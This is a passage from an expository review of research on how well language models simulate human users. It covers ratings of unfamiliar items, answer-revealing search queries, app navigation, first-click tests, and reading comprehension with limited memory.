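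F and S also depend on the assumption that good and bad facts shift ratings by equal amounts. The negative F for household chemicals gives some reason to doubt this, since familiarity is unlikely to make a chemical seem more dangerous. If familiarity added 0.1 points, good facts added 0.185 and bad facts subtracted 0.665, the two differences would be unchanged. The change of sign in d_neg doesn't depend on the assumption, and it matters more in practice. A team that checks only the overall average of simulated ratings may miss errors in opposite directions because they cancel out. A company that tests a new brand name against an established one would see the established name do better partly because it is already familiar to the model.

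### What real people would do with the same names

Lee and colleagues tested no people, and people who have heard of neither item might also prefer the real one, because a name alone can affect ratings. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) asked students to rate the harmfulness of invented food additives on a 7-point scale. A group of 20 students rated additives with hard-to-pronounce names like "Hnegripitrom" 4.12 on average, and those with easier names like "Magnalroxate" 3.70. A second group of 15 gave 4.76 and 3.68. These differences are at least as large as the one Lee and colleagues found. If real names are easier to say than their invented counterparts, people who know nothing about either item might show a gap like the models'.

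A later series of studies, *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, weakens this explanation. The effect depended strongly on which names the researchers used, and with a new set it reappeared only when the harder names were also longer. The choice of names could also affect the paired test, since each real item had only one twin and any single invented name may have quirks. With 88 pairs, many quirks should average out, and dropping the ten items with the largest differences still leaves a gap of 0.23 points. But a consistent difference between real and invented names would not average out, and Lee and colleagues report that their matching of names missed one of their own targets. When the models rated the twins with no persona, the twins of favourable items scored 0.79 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, so the invented names themselves carried hints of good or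 bad.

I doubt the sound of names explains everything, given how closely the ratings of household chemicals followed the record. But real chemical names contain meaningful parts, and a person who has never heard of a substance may still distrust it if its name contains "chlor". It would be easy to settle this by showing the same pairs to people who know neither item. If they also rate the real ones a third of a point higher, the models have reproduced a human tendency and the gap is not a defect.

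### Search queries that contain the answer

*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) compares search queries written by models with those written by people. It uses 100 search tasks, each with a short backstory. Crowd workers had read only the backstory and typed what they would search for, producing 10,835 queries. Ma and colleagues had eight models do the same under five prompts and analysed 77,004 of the resulting queries.

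In one search task, a friend is worried about her health after visiting Britain during the outbreak of mad cow disease. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model produced "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". Someone who knows to search for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease already knows much of what the friend wants to learn.

To count such cases, Ma and colleagues traced where each concept in a query could have come from, a method they call concept provenance. A concept may come from the backstory, or from the vocabulary of the crowd workers, even if only one of them used it. They flag a concept as answer-side if it appears in neither, is prominent in the documents that answer the question and is not a generic word. The intrusion rate of a query is then:

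intrusion rate = answer-side concepts / all non-generic concepts

A query with five non-generic concepts, two of them answer-side, would have a rate of 40 percent. Across all the models' queries, 7.40 percent of non-generic concepts were answer-side, and such concepts appeared in 97 of the 100 tasks. The rate depended far more on the task than on the model or prompt.

The flag is not very precise. Three people checked 220 flagged cases and judged that 45.5 percent of the concepts would require research, below the 50 percent threshold that Ma and colleagues had set in advance. Precision rises to 68.2 percent if concepts that a person would know only from personal experience also count. If the checked cases are typical, the true rate is closer to 5 percent than 7 percent.

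Every prompt produced some queries with flagged concepts. With a plain prompt, 33.5 percent of queries contained at least one. Telling the model to avoid concepts that the backstory didn't support, and giving an example, lowered this to 20.7 percent. Telling it to act as an expert raised it to 41.5 percent, but the intrusion rate fell because the expert queries were longer and flagged concepts made up a smaller part of each.

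Filtering the queries afterwards worked much better. For each task, Ma and colleagues picked the query with the fewest flagged concepts from several hundred candidates. They found a query with none in 99 of the 100 tasks, and the average intrusion rate fell from 6.23 percent for a random pick to 0.06 percent. The chosen queries were somewhat worse at finding relevant documents, but most of that loss disappeared when the filter also favoured words that many crowd workers had used. For 40 tasks that had flagged concepts in the original pool, they also had the models write new queries with a list of the specific concepts to avoid. Of these new queries, 94.9 percent had no flagged concepts. Listing the concepts to avoid seems to work better than telling a model in general terms to stay within what the person knows.

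These figures cover only the cases the method detects, because the same program flags concepts and checks whether the filter has succeeded. A query with no flagged concepts may still differ from one a person would write. The models' queries and the crowd workers' queries retrieved quite different documents, and flagged concepts explained less than 2 percent of the variation in search quality. Most of the mismatch came from other differences in wording.

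The filter also needs dozens of real people's queries for each task, and a team that already has those has less reason to simulate them. It can only catch knowledge that shows up in words, so when a simulated newcomer taps the compass or gives a chemical 4 instead of 3, it has no suspicious term to remove.

### Why asking the simulated user is not enough

Asking the simulated user what it knows catches some failures. When Lee and colleagues gave the models only a profile of a person with little knowledge, the personas claimed to recognise 14.3 percent of the favourable real items and none of the twins. A team that gets such an answer knows its persona prompt is too weak.

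A "no" in the direct check is much weaker evidence, because the prompt had just stated that the persona had never heard of the item, and a model could pass by repeating that statement. Rating the item is a different task, since the statement of ignorance doesn't specify which number to choose. In the main experiment, the same models that always answered no in the direct check rated favourable real items higher than those items' twins.

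Reading the model's reasoning has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that 98.8 percent of reasoning models' written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had the larger gaps. On the question about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, a Gemini model's reasoning included the rarity of lasting ceasefires and a starting point of 10 to 20 percent. Its forecast was 4 percent, and no ceasefire occurred. This case is weak evidence of a leak, since a careful forecaster might also have gone that low, but nothing in the reasoning would have alerted a reader to one. Think-aloud remarks have the same weakness, because a simulated newcomer can wonder aloud what the compass means and then tap it anyway.

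A second model can't reliably do the checking either, because the curse of knowledge affects it too. Ma and colleagues asked six models to judge where concepts in the queries had come from. Of the concepts that human annotators had marked as requiring research, the models classed 16 to 32 percent as common knowledge. The models agreed with each other far more than with the annotators, so adding more models would mostly repeat the same mistake.

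A design team can learn more by removing cues the model could recognize and watching how its behavior changes. For instance, it could replace the compass with an invented symbol and remove any label from the code. If the simulated newcomer then takes much longer to find the lessons, it had been relying on the compass's meaning. Real newcomers may know that meaning too, and the team would have to test both versions with some of them to find out how many do.

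## Clicking and finding the way through an interface

A simulated newcomer that can't interpret a compass icon may still search for the lessons differently from a person. People who can't find something tap around, go back, misremember where they saw it and sometimes give up. A useful simulated user has to make roughly the same navigation mistakes.

### Ten people and sixteen model runs

Zhong and colleagues compared people and models directly in the first of the two studies in their cognitive walkthrough paper. They used two mobile apps, one for learning languages and one for booking trips, and designed six tasks for each around places where users might get stuck. Ten people took part, five on each app, and none had used their app before. They thought aloud over a shared screen and told the researcher where to tap. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from screenshots in much the same way, with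 another agent playing the researcher. GPT-4 went through each app five times and Gemini three times, for a total of 16 runs.

| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Divergence from the correct paths | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Failure points per person or run | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Based on the completion rates, people failed about seven of 60 attempts, GPT-4 failed none of 60 and Gemini failed one of 36. The tasks required 7.4 steps on average, so the models made almost no unnecessary moves, while people made about three per task. The third row gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Zhong and colleagues compared both people and models with the correct paths, not with each other, so the scores show that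 people strayed further but not whether the models' few detours resembled people's.

The 16 model runs together revealed only three potential failure points, compared with ten from people. Zhong and colleagues counted a failure point whenever an explanation showed confusion or uncertainty, so the count depends on how the explanations were worded. One participant, looking for a lesson on food and drink, saw both a list of courses and a section on everyday conversation. She said both seemed reasonable and she wasn't sure what to do. The model's answer also included the point that either could work, but it ranked the courses higher and the run continued. That answer didn't count as confusion, although a designer who read it would have learned that the two options compete.

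### Trying things out and misremembering

When people were unsure, they often tried several options in turn. A participant looking for a podcast about German tapped "Live", where she expected to find anything with audio, then "Review", and finally "Explore", where the podcasts were. She said that as a new user she wanted to see what each section contained and had no particular order in mind. The model also considered "Live", but rated it less likely and went straight to "Explore".

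Zhong and colleagues describe the model as more rational than the participant, but her approach was also sensible. A wrong tap takes her a second or two, and what she finds may help her with the next task. The wrong tap also helps the designer, who learns that "Live" sounds like a place for podcasts.

People also acted on false memories. One participant thought she had seen the setting for a weekly goal under the learning plan, when it was under the profile icon. Another was about to open the learning plan, the correct place to find the food lesson, but then misremembered seeing something relevant under "Review" and went there instead. The models never made this kind of mistake. At every step they received the earlier screenshots and their own earlier choices and reasons. Zhong and colleagues think that people with such a record might not have made these mistakes either.

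Agents don't always take the shortest route. The simulated shoppers in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), a study of an online shopping assistant, tended to click around widely. They chose different products from the human shoppers, but they still put something in the cart in nearly every session and rarely reported frustration. An agent can evidently make many extra clicks without getting lost the way people do.

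### How much the instructions explain

The instructions probably account for some of the models' efficiency. Zhong and colleagues first tried a simple prompt, and the model's choices looked random. Asked to find the food lesson, it tapped an advertisement for unlocking all the German courses, and on other runs it chose the profile icon or "Review". They then told it to list every plausible action, rate each one and pick the best, and its navigation improved greatly.

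The participant with the false memory also chose "Review" on the same task, so the discarded prompt had led the model to make at least one wrong turn that a person also made. That doesn't make it a better simulation, because a model tapping at random among five icons will hit the same wrong ones as people fairly often. The researchers removed the model's errors before anyone had compared them with people's. The final prompt told the model to "be exploratory", but this had little visible effect alongside the instruction to rate every option.

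A prompt can also make a simulated user less thorough. *We Ran an Experiment with Synthetic Users* (Rössler, 2026) compared five ChatGPT sessions with five human ones on a pricing page. ChatGPT at first worked through every combination of plans, so Rössler told it to skim, avoid too much arithmetic and stop at the first answer that looked good enough. On one task, all five people missed the cheapest option. Three of the five simulated users missed it too, and chose the same $675 plan for the same reason. On another task, all five simulated users found the right answer, but only three of the five people did.

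With five in each group, the gap on that second task could easily be chance, and Rössler co-founded Userbrain, which sells tests with real users. He also describes a practical difficulty that doesn't depend on the numbers. He adjusted the prompt until the sessions seemed human, but he could check that judgement only by running the human sessions as well.

*Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* points out that developers mostly train these agents to complete tasks, without explicitly modelling how people behave. An instruction to act like an ordinary user therefore conflicts with that training.

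### Where the first click lands

In a first-click test, participants see a picture of a screen and a task, and click where they would start. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) repeated 12 such studies with OpenAI's models. Organisations had run the original studies for their own purposes, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks in total. Most of the pictures showed desktop websites. In the main condition, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole sample, including its mix of ages, education and relevant experience, and estimated how many people would click each part of the screen.

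The distribution of simulated clicks differed significantly from the real one in 53 percent of the tasks, or 24 of the 45. The most-clicked element was the same in 71 percent, or 32 tasks. The average Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, was 0.48. If p is an element's share of the real clicks, q its share of the simulated clicks and m the average of the two, then:

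distance = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

The sums run over all the elements, and the result lies between 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose that 50 percent of real participants click the menu, 25 percent the search box, 15 percent a banner and 10 percent the contact link, while 90 percent of simulated clicks go to the menu and 10 percent to the search box. The distance is then 0.44, a little below the study's average. The menu is the top choice in both groups, but the simulation misses the 25 percent of participants who clicked the banner or the contact link, who may be the people the designer most needs to know about.

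It is hard to say how bad 0.48 is, because two groups of real people would also differ somewhat, and Kuric and colleagues don't report by how much. The tasks without a significant difference aren't necessarily good matches, since a statistical test can miss a real difference when few people took part.

### One element takes nearly all the clicks

On most screens, GPT-4.1 gave the overwhelming majority of clicks to one element, which Kuric and colleagues call the "victor". The victor was always related in meaning to the task, but it wasn't always the right answer or the one that people preferred. The remaining clicks were scattered over other elements, including some that almost no real participant had chosen. For example, the simulated users clicked the search box when most real participants had used the navigation menu. They also rarely clicked banners that people expected to be clickable,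 or labels that people had misunderstood.

Real participants also converged on one element when the task contained all or part of its label. If a task is to renew a library card and the page has a "Renew library card" button, most people will presumably click it. Researchers try to avoid such tasks because they give the answer away and mainly test whether people can match words. Simulations will therefore tend to look most accurate on tasks that reveal little about the design. Kuric and colleagues kept these tasks because real studies contain them, and they suspect that agreement would be lower without them.

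The explanations for the clicks had similar weaknesses. Some real participants said they knew where to look only because they had seen the place in an earlier task. One simulated participant claimed it found the answer easily after scanning to the bottom of the page, when everything relevant was at the top. Other simulated participants complained about loading speed, although they were shown a still picture.

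### Changing the model and the persona

Kuric and colleagues varied the set-up to see whether the clicks became more human-like. They measured how many elements received at least one click and the normalised entropy of the clicks, which is 0 when every click lands on the same element and 1 when the clicks are spread evenly.

| | Entropy | Elements clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 0.61 | 9.0 |
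| GPT-4.1, whole population | 0.43 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, whole population | 0.54 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1, one person at a time | 0.02 | 1.2 |

GPT-5.2, a newer model that can reason before answering, spread its clicks more widely than GPT-4.1 but was not noticeably more accurate. In one case it predicted a misunderstanding of a label that GPT-4.1 had missed, but elsewhere it made GPT-4.1's errors worse. Turning off its reasoning did not significantly change the clicks, nor did lowering either of the two settings that control how random GPT-4.1's output is. Kuric and colleagues didn't try raising those settings. Doing so might add variety, but random variety wouldn't put the clicks where people put them.

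Replacing the description of the sample with a generic one didn't change the clicks significantly either. When GPT-4.1 played one person at a time, each with a detailed profile, nearly all of the simulated people clicked the same element, and the distribution of clicks differed significantly from the real one in 96 percent of tasks.

This last result matters most for simulating users. A model that returns click counts for a whole population predicts what users will do without playing any one of them. Systems such as UXAgent run one persona at a time, so the 96 percent is more relevant to them than the 53 percent. An agent that navigates a site has more chances to vary than one that makes a single click, but a team that runs 50 personas through a screen may still get roughly the same opinion from all of them.

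### How far to trust the first-click study

The models couldn't reliably point to a position in the picture, so Kuric and colleagues gave them a written list of clickable areas with each one's label, type and location, such as a "Sign in" menu item in the upper right. The list made the task easier in one respect, because the models didn't have to notice the areas themselves, and it included only areas that real people had clicked or that stood out about as much. But a list of labels also makes it easy to choose by matching words, which seems to be why the models favoured certain areas. An agent working from the picture alone might have weaker favourites, or different ones.

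All three authors work for UXtweak, which hosted the original studies on its platform and sells research with real participants. They declare no competing interests, but their company could lose business if simulated participants work. They write with some hostility, calling the use of synthetic participants "particularly untenable". The click counts leave little room for bias, but the choice of which odd answers to highlight leaves more. Other researchers can't check the counts or that choice because the client data are private, although the prompts are public. Each condition was run only once, after trials with three runs showed little variation.

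I would put most weight on the lack of variety among the individual personas. It is so large that it would show up whichever statistic was used, and it is consistent with the walkthrough study, in which the models stayed close to the correct path.

### Tests with newer models

Lewis and Sauro reviewed 12 peer-reviewed papers in *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users* and noted that even those from 2026 used older models than were then available. None of the 12 was a quantitative study of user experience. Two papers from autumn 2026 provide more current evidence.

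*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 could predict a person's next action from recorded sessions of people working on desktop computers. The model made 1,208 predictions over 100 tasks. As an ordinary agent, it predicted 52.2 percent of the actions exactly. Telling it to simulate a human user raised this only to 53.7 percent.

COGENT, their own system, reached 59.8 percent. It splits each step into stages, including noticing, remembering, interpreting and deciding whether to carry on. Each stage works mainly with what earlier stages pass on. If the noticing stage misses a button, the agent can't choose to click it just because it was on the screen. This imitates a real user's limits more directly than a persona prompt does.

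The gain was less certain when the agents worked on their own. On 43 Windows tasks, COGENT's sequences of actions were closer to people's than those of a single agent told to act as a user. But an agent that generated five proposals per step and took a majority vote did about as well, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation. Every version's sequences differed from people's roughly twice as much as people's differed from each other. The human recordings came only from sighted users who had succeeded, so the comparison left out people who got stuck.

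COGENT also lets a researcher edit what the simulated user remembers. In one demonstration, an agent with an empty memory tried several icons and took six actions to open the file manager, while an agent with the icons' meanings in its memory opened it with the first click. The first agent's search looks much like a newcomer's. However, each agent was run only once, with no people for comparison, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training still influences how it interprets a screen when the memory is empty.

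Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reduced that problem by choosing software that was unlikely to be in the models' training data. They set 84 tasks in 15 keyboard-operated text-terminal programs created between January and May 2026. Six experienced terminal users succeeded on 76.4 percent of first attempts, and an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 82.9 percent.

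These rates are close, but the agent and the people often failed at different tasks. The rank correlation between their per-task success rates was only 0.35, and its 95 percent confidence interval included zero. On five tasks the agent usually succeeded where people usually failed, and on six it was the other way round. The similar overall rates are therefore little evidence that the agent would find the problems that people have.

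The agent matched people better on effort. Tasks that took people more keystrokes generally took the agent more too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, though part of this reflects how much text each task required. With ordinary typing excluded, the correlation was 0.48. The mix of keys was quite different, with keys for moving around the screen making up 42 percent of people's input and 14 percent of the agent's. Deletions made up 8 percent of people's input and 1 percent of the agent's. People's greater use of both resembles the exploring and correcting that Zhong and colleagues saw in their participants, although the people here had used terminals for years.

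Hu and colleagues also compared whole sequences of keystrokes. The agent's sequences resembled a person's about as much as two people's resembled each other, which seems to contradict the result for COGENT. The results probably differ because people varied a lot in how they used these programs, while Chi and colleagues' ratio gives extra weight to tasks that people do in much the same way. Repeated runs of the agent were far more alike than different people were, so although one run may be a passable substitute for one person, ten runs are a poor substitute for a group of ten.

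### Older and less experienced users

Nearly all the people in these comparisons were comfortable with technology. Eight of the ten participants in the walkthrough study were between 18 and 23, and eight used similar apps at least two to five times a month. They didn't know the product, but they knew how apps generally work. All the terminal users had more than five years of programming experience.

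Researchers have simulated older users but have rarely checked the results against real ones. Chowdhury and colleagues gave some agents the persona of a retiree in their 70s and others the persona of a professional in their mid-20s. The older personas expressed negative thoughts 19 percent of the time and the younger ones 15 percent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Chowdhury and colleagues see this as consistent with reports that older people have more trouble with online banking and shopping. But the model could have produced the difference from a stereotype, and no older people did the tasks for comparison. SimUser recruited older adults but compared only the feedback from people and agents, not their routes through the app.

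*ElderBench* (2026) contains 249 smartphone tasks in 20 Android apps, drawn from interviews with older adults and worded as indirectly and incompletely as they described them. The benchmark tests whether an agent can complete the tasks for an older person, whereas a simulated user should get stuck where that person would. The tasks could help test simulated older users, but researchers would also need recordings of older adults attempting them. Older adults probably fail more often than the young participants in the walkthrough study. If so, an agent that completes 97 to 100 percent of its tasks will be even further from their completion rate.

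## Reading and understanding a text

The newcomer who can't find the lessons needs knowledge that her screen doesn't give her. In a reading test, by contrast, the answers are normally in the text, and people get questions wrong because they skim, forget, overlook a "not" or don't know a word. A simulated reader therefore has to read as imperfectly as a person does, but a language model takes in the whole page and can refer back to any part of it.

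### Norwegian pupils and simulated fifth-graders

The largest direct comparison, *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026), analyses 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. Each pupil read about seven texts in a 45-minute session and answered questions on them. The study used 156 texts and 750 questions. One question, for example, asks what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil on New Year's Eve to wish for love. The questions were multiple choice, true or false, or lists in which pupils had to tick every correct box.

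Balog and Bakken split the pupils into two groups, keeping each class together. They simulated the first group and used the second to measure how much two groups of real pupils differ. The real pupils in the first group averaged 68.7 percent correct, and those in the second averaged 66.1 percent.

Six models then took the same tests, with a prompt to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly". The models scored between 95.6 and 98.5 percent. Balog and Bakken also tried a Norwegian prompt on two of the models, and it made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the more capable models were worse simulators.

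Random guessing averaged only 37.8 percent, yet its scores were distributed more like the pupils' than any model's were. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the pupils' scores was 0.518 for guessing and 0.634 to 0.773 for the models, compared with 0.006 between the two groups of pupils. The models' scores clustered near the top of the scale, where few pupils scored, while the guessers' scores were too low but more spread out. Nobody would use a random guesser as a simulated pupil, so a closer match between score distributions can be weak evidence of a good simulation.

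### Limiting how much the model remembers

Balog and Bakken's remedy is to restrict what the model can use when it answers. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes down at most C facts from it, without answering any questions.
2. The program deletes the text from the model's input.
3. The model receives the facts and a question, and answers as a fifth-grader would from the facts alone.

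Two versions imitate two ways of taking a test. In single-pass reading, the model picks its facts before it sees any question, and C is 4, based on psychological research suggesting that adults can hold about four items in working memory and children no more than that. In targeted scanning, the model sees the question first and searches the text for up to two relevant facts.

Suppose that in a text about a class trip, the bus leaves at 9:00, the drive takes two hours and the ferry leaves at 10:30. The question is whether the class will catch the ferry. It won't, because the bus arrives at 11:00, but working this out takes all three facts. If C is 2 and the model keeps the two departure times, it may answer yes because 9:00 is before 10:30. A child who had forgotten the length of the drive could easily make the same mistake. If the model instead keeps the length of the drive and the ferry's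 departure time, it can only guess.

Few of the real questions are like this. Balog and Bakken classed 668 of the 750 as mainly requiring pupils to locate information, and a model that scans the text for a particular answer will usually find it. This is probably why targeted scanning still left the models 23 to 28 points above the pupils. Single-pass reading brought them within 3 to 13 points of the pupils. The texts had an average of nearly five questions each, so four facts chosen in advance often didn't include the one needed to answer a question.

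The model retains what it learned in training after the text is deleted. A model that kept no fact about Brazilian underwear may already have learned of the custom, or may choose red because red suggests love, as a child might. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that the model can still use its general knowledge and rule out unlikely options. They also point out that it selects and records facts expertly, while a ten-year-old may remember a funny detail and miss the main point.

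### The average, the spread and the hard questions

A simulated class can match real pupils' average score without matching the spread of their scores or which questions they find hard. The table shows this for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The last column is the correlation between the shares of real and simulated pupils who answered each question correctly. It would be 1 if the two shares rose and fell together perfectly, and about 0 if they were unrelated.

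| | Gap in average score (points) | Divergence of score distributions | Correlation of item difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Persona prompt only | 28.5 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| Told to get about two thirds right | 7.3 | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Correct answers made wrong at random | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.266 |
| Single-pass reading, 4 facts | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
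| 4 facts kept at random from 12 | 3.0 | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| Targeted scanning, 2 facts | 23.8 | 0.470 | 0.454 |

For the fifth row, Balog and Bakken took the answers from the persona prompt and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average matched. This procedure doesn't simulate reading, but it produced a distribution of scores almost as close to the pupils' as single-pass reading did. Most of the improvement in the distribution therefore seems to come from lowering the average, so it is weak evidence that the model with four facts reads like a child.

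Simply telling the model to get about two thirds right worked fairly well here. But the instruction had little effect on Llama 3.3, the other model that Balog and Bakken tested this way, which still scored 27.7 points above the pupils.

None of the methods did well on the hard questions. Across all six models, the correlations for the persona prompt and the two reading strategies ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, compared with 0.895 between the two groups of pupils. Random guessing reached 0.409 without reading the text, probably because of the question formats. A guesser gets half the true-or-false questions right but rarely ticks exactly the right set of boxes, and pupils also found the tick-box questions hardest. Only targeted scanning beat guessing, with four of the six models and by less than 0.05 in each case.

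Scanning did better on the 82 questions that ask pupils to combine information or reflect on the text, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 for the two models analysed. A limit of two facts should matter most on these questions. But Balog and Bakken give no figure for guessing on this subset, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from the formats.

In the second-to-last row, the model listed 12 important facts and the program kept four at random, which worked about as well as letting the model choose the four. The number of facts kept seems to matter more than which ones, at least among facts the model has already picked as important. Limiting the number is enough to imitate a class's average, but someone writing a leaflet needs to know which facts readers will forget.

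Changing C did not solve the problem either. When the single-pass reader could keep more facts, its scores moved away from the pupils', while its match on the hard questions stayed the same or improved.

Another limitation of the spread is that every simulated pupil had the same persona, a typical fifth-grader, whereas the real pupils came from three grades and included strong and weak readers. The simulated pupils could differ only through randomness in the model's output and the questions they answered, which narrows the spread. Luck can also make equally able pupils look like a class of mixed ability. Each pupil answered about 30 questions. If all the simulated pupils had the same 69 percent chance of answering each one correctly, about a third would still score more than 8 percentage points from the average. A fairer test of persona prompts would include weak and strong readers in realistic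 proportions.

### Forgetting different things from people

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) also arrived independently at a four-item memory in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.9 digits on average, and the models 20. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory had little consistent effect. When the models had to save what they read as four short notes and answer from those notes, their scores moved closer to people's on most tasks.

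The models still made different mistakes from people. When models that had been reminded of human memory limits got a sequence wrong, they gave the right number of digits 87 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people, and often changed just one or two digits. The models with four notes tended to leave off the end of the sequence, which was unusual for people.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether such a reader could predict which texts people would remember better. They wrote ten biographies of fictional people, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Each biography had four versions: one in simple language, one in harder language, one that repeated the key facts and one with irrelevant details added. A hundred people each read one text and answered ten questions from memory. When comparing two texts, the best simulated reader, a small Llama model with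 four notes, matched the human results on which was harder roughly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Each text had only two or three human readers, so the human results are uncertain, and even a perfect simulation would have disagreed with them fairly often.

In *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), the simulated readers could also answer "I don't know". Thirty science and engineering students answered questions on 30 research topics before and after reading about them. Soós and colleagues then built a simulator in steps and compared its answers with the students' after each one.

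| | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| + five personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| + answering from a short memory | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| + "I don't know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| + sampled answers | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The memory limit removed about 13 points of excess accuracy, and the last two additions removed another 39. To sample an answer, the model assigns a probability to every option and the program draws one at random using those probabilities. If the right answer has a probability of 60 percent, the simulated readers choose it about 60 percent of the time, whereas a model asked for a single answer might choose it every time.

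The match is close partly because Soós and colleagues based the five personas on how these students had answered and adjusted the simulator's settings to the same data. One persona avoids answering unless the answer is obvious, and another tends to misremember a detail, such as the direction of a change. The match doesn't show that the simulator would predict other readers' answers.

A second experiment, with new articles and readers recruited online, gives a better idea of that. It measured learning as a share of what readers could still learn:

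gain = (share correct after reading − share correct before) / (1 − share correct before)

Learning gain is the share of the possible improvement that a reader achieves, so going from 40 to 70 percent correct is a gain of 0.5. Real readers averaged 0.719 with one program's articles and 0.777 with another's, while the simulator gave 0.330 and 0.378. It ranked the two programs correctly, which it had a 50 percent chance of doing by guessing, but its gains were less than half those of real readers. Its results for individual topics were only weakly related to real readers' results. Soós and colleagues use it to filter drafts before testing with real readers, where a rough ranking can still save time.

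### Weaker models as readers

If a capable model reads too well, a less capable one might be a better stand-in for a novice. *JRE-L* (Jiang, Shi and Luo, 2025) uses this idea to write popular science articles. One model writes an article from a research abstract, and a smaller one plays a general reader, picking out the technical terms and explaining them in notes. A third model, the editor, checks the notes for signs that the reader had difficulty and suggests changes to the writer. If the reader can say only that a "paper-based microfluidic diagnostic test" is combined with deep learning, the editor can infer that the article hasn't explained the test.

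The method assumes that whatever confuses a small model will also confuse a person without specialist knowledge. But a small model can have a large vocabulary and still follow instructions poorly, while a layperson usually knows fewer terms and follows instructions well. The prompt also lets the model use "specialized knowledge" when the article doesn't explain a term. One set of published notes describes blockchain as a distributed ledger that needs no central authority, while the finished article says only that blockchain keeps information protected and safe from tampering. If the model can supply such a definition itself, the editor won't learn that the article lacks one.

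Jiang and colleagues' results give little evidence that the reader's weakness is what matters. The researchers scored the articles with formulas based on features such as sentence length, word length and familiar vocabulary, where a lower score means easier reading. The average was 11.26 without a reader, 10.69 with a reader of 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 10.73 with one of 7 billion. The notes therefore helped, but about equally with either reader.

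Jiang and colleagues also did not test whether laypeople understood the articles. All four raters had a master's degree or were studying for one. The researchers also tried giving the reader comprehension questions instead of having it take notes, but this worked less well, possibly because the questions were poor.

The other studies offer some support for using weaker models as simulated readers. In Wang and colleagues' test of biographies, the best simulated reader was one of the smallest models tested. Balog and Bakken matched the pupils' average most closely with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rather than a more capable model. But both readers also had a memory limit. With only a persona prompt, even the lowest-scoring model in the Norwegian study scored 27 points above the pupils.

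### Hospital instructions and other public documents

Pupils' texts and science news differ from the documents that organisations most need people to understand. Few studies directly compare simulated and real readers on such documents. The clearest is *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which concerns the instructions patients receive when they leave hospital. Ninety-nine members of the public each read three of four summaries, imagining that they were the patient, and answered ten questions about each. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions with personas that specified age, gender, ethnicity, education and how often the person saw a doctor or visited an emergency room.

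The models matched people better on questions about the content than on questions about how clear or difficult it seemed. On the content questions, all four models answered more like people with a college degree than like people without one. The models also chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. A hospital that relied on the models would probably miss some of the confusion among the patients who most need clearer instructions. Ma, Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations only to screen materials, alongside tests with people.

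In an earlier version of the study, *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 30 percent of people rated a long, technical summary somewhat or extremely difficult, but GPT-4 never did. When asked which activities or foods the patient should avoid, GPT-4 tended to choose strenuous exercise, while people more often said they didn't know. Avoiding strenuous exercise is common medical advice, so the model may have used general knowledge to fill a gap in its understanding of the document, which a confused patient could not do.

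Several of the content questions in both versions take the form "Do you know your diagnosis?", and a patient who answers yes may be wrong. The two versions seem to report the same survey, since the numbers of participants in each age group are almost identical. But the earlier version lists 58 men and 35 women, and the later one lists 58 women and 35 men, so the comparisons between men and women deserve little weight.

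Developers can describe how a simulated patient gets confused. *DischargeBench* (2026) uses simulated patients to test language models that explain discharge instructions. It defines a patient with low health literacy as someone who misreads dosing intervals and nods to hide confusion. This is closer to real misunderstanding than a persona that merely lacks a degree, but a model told to misread an interval may not make the same mistake as a real patient.

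No comparable study seems to exist for consent forms, contracts or product instructions. The closest work on privacy, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (2026), examines what simulated people think and do about privacy, but not whether they understand a privacy policy.

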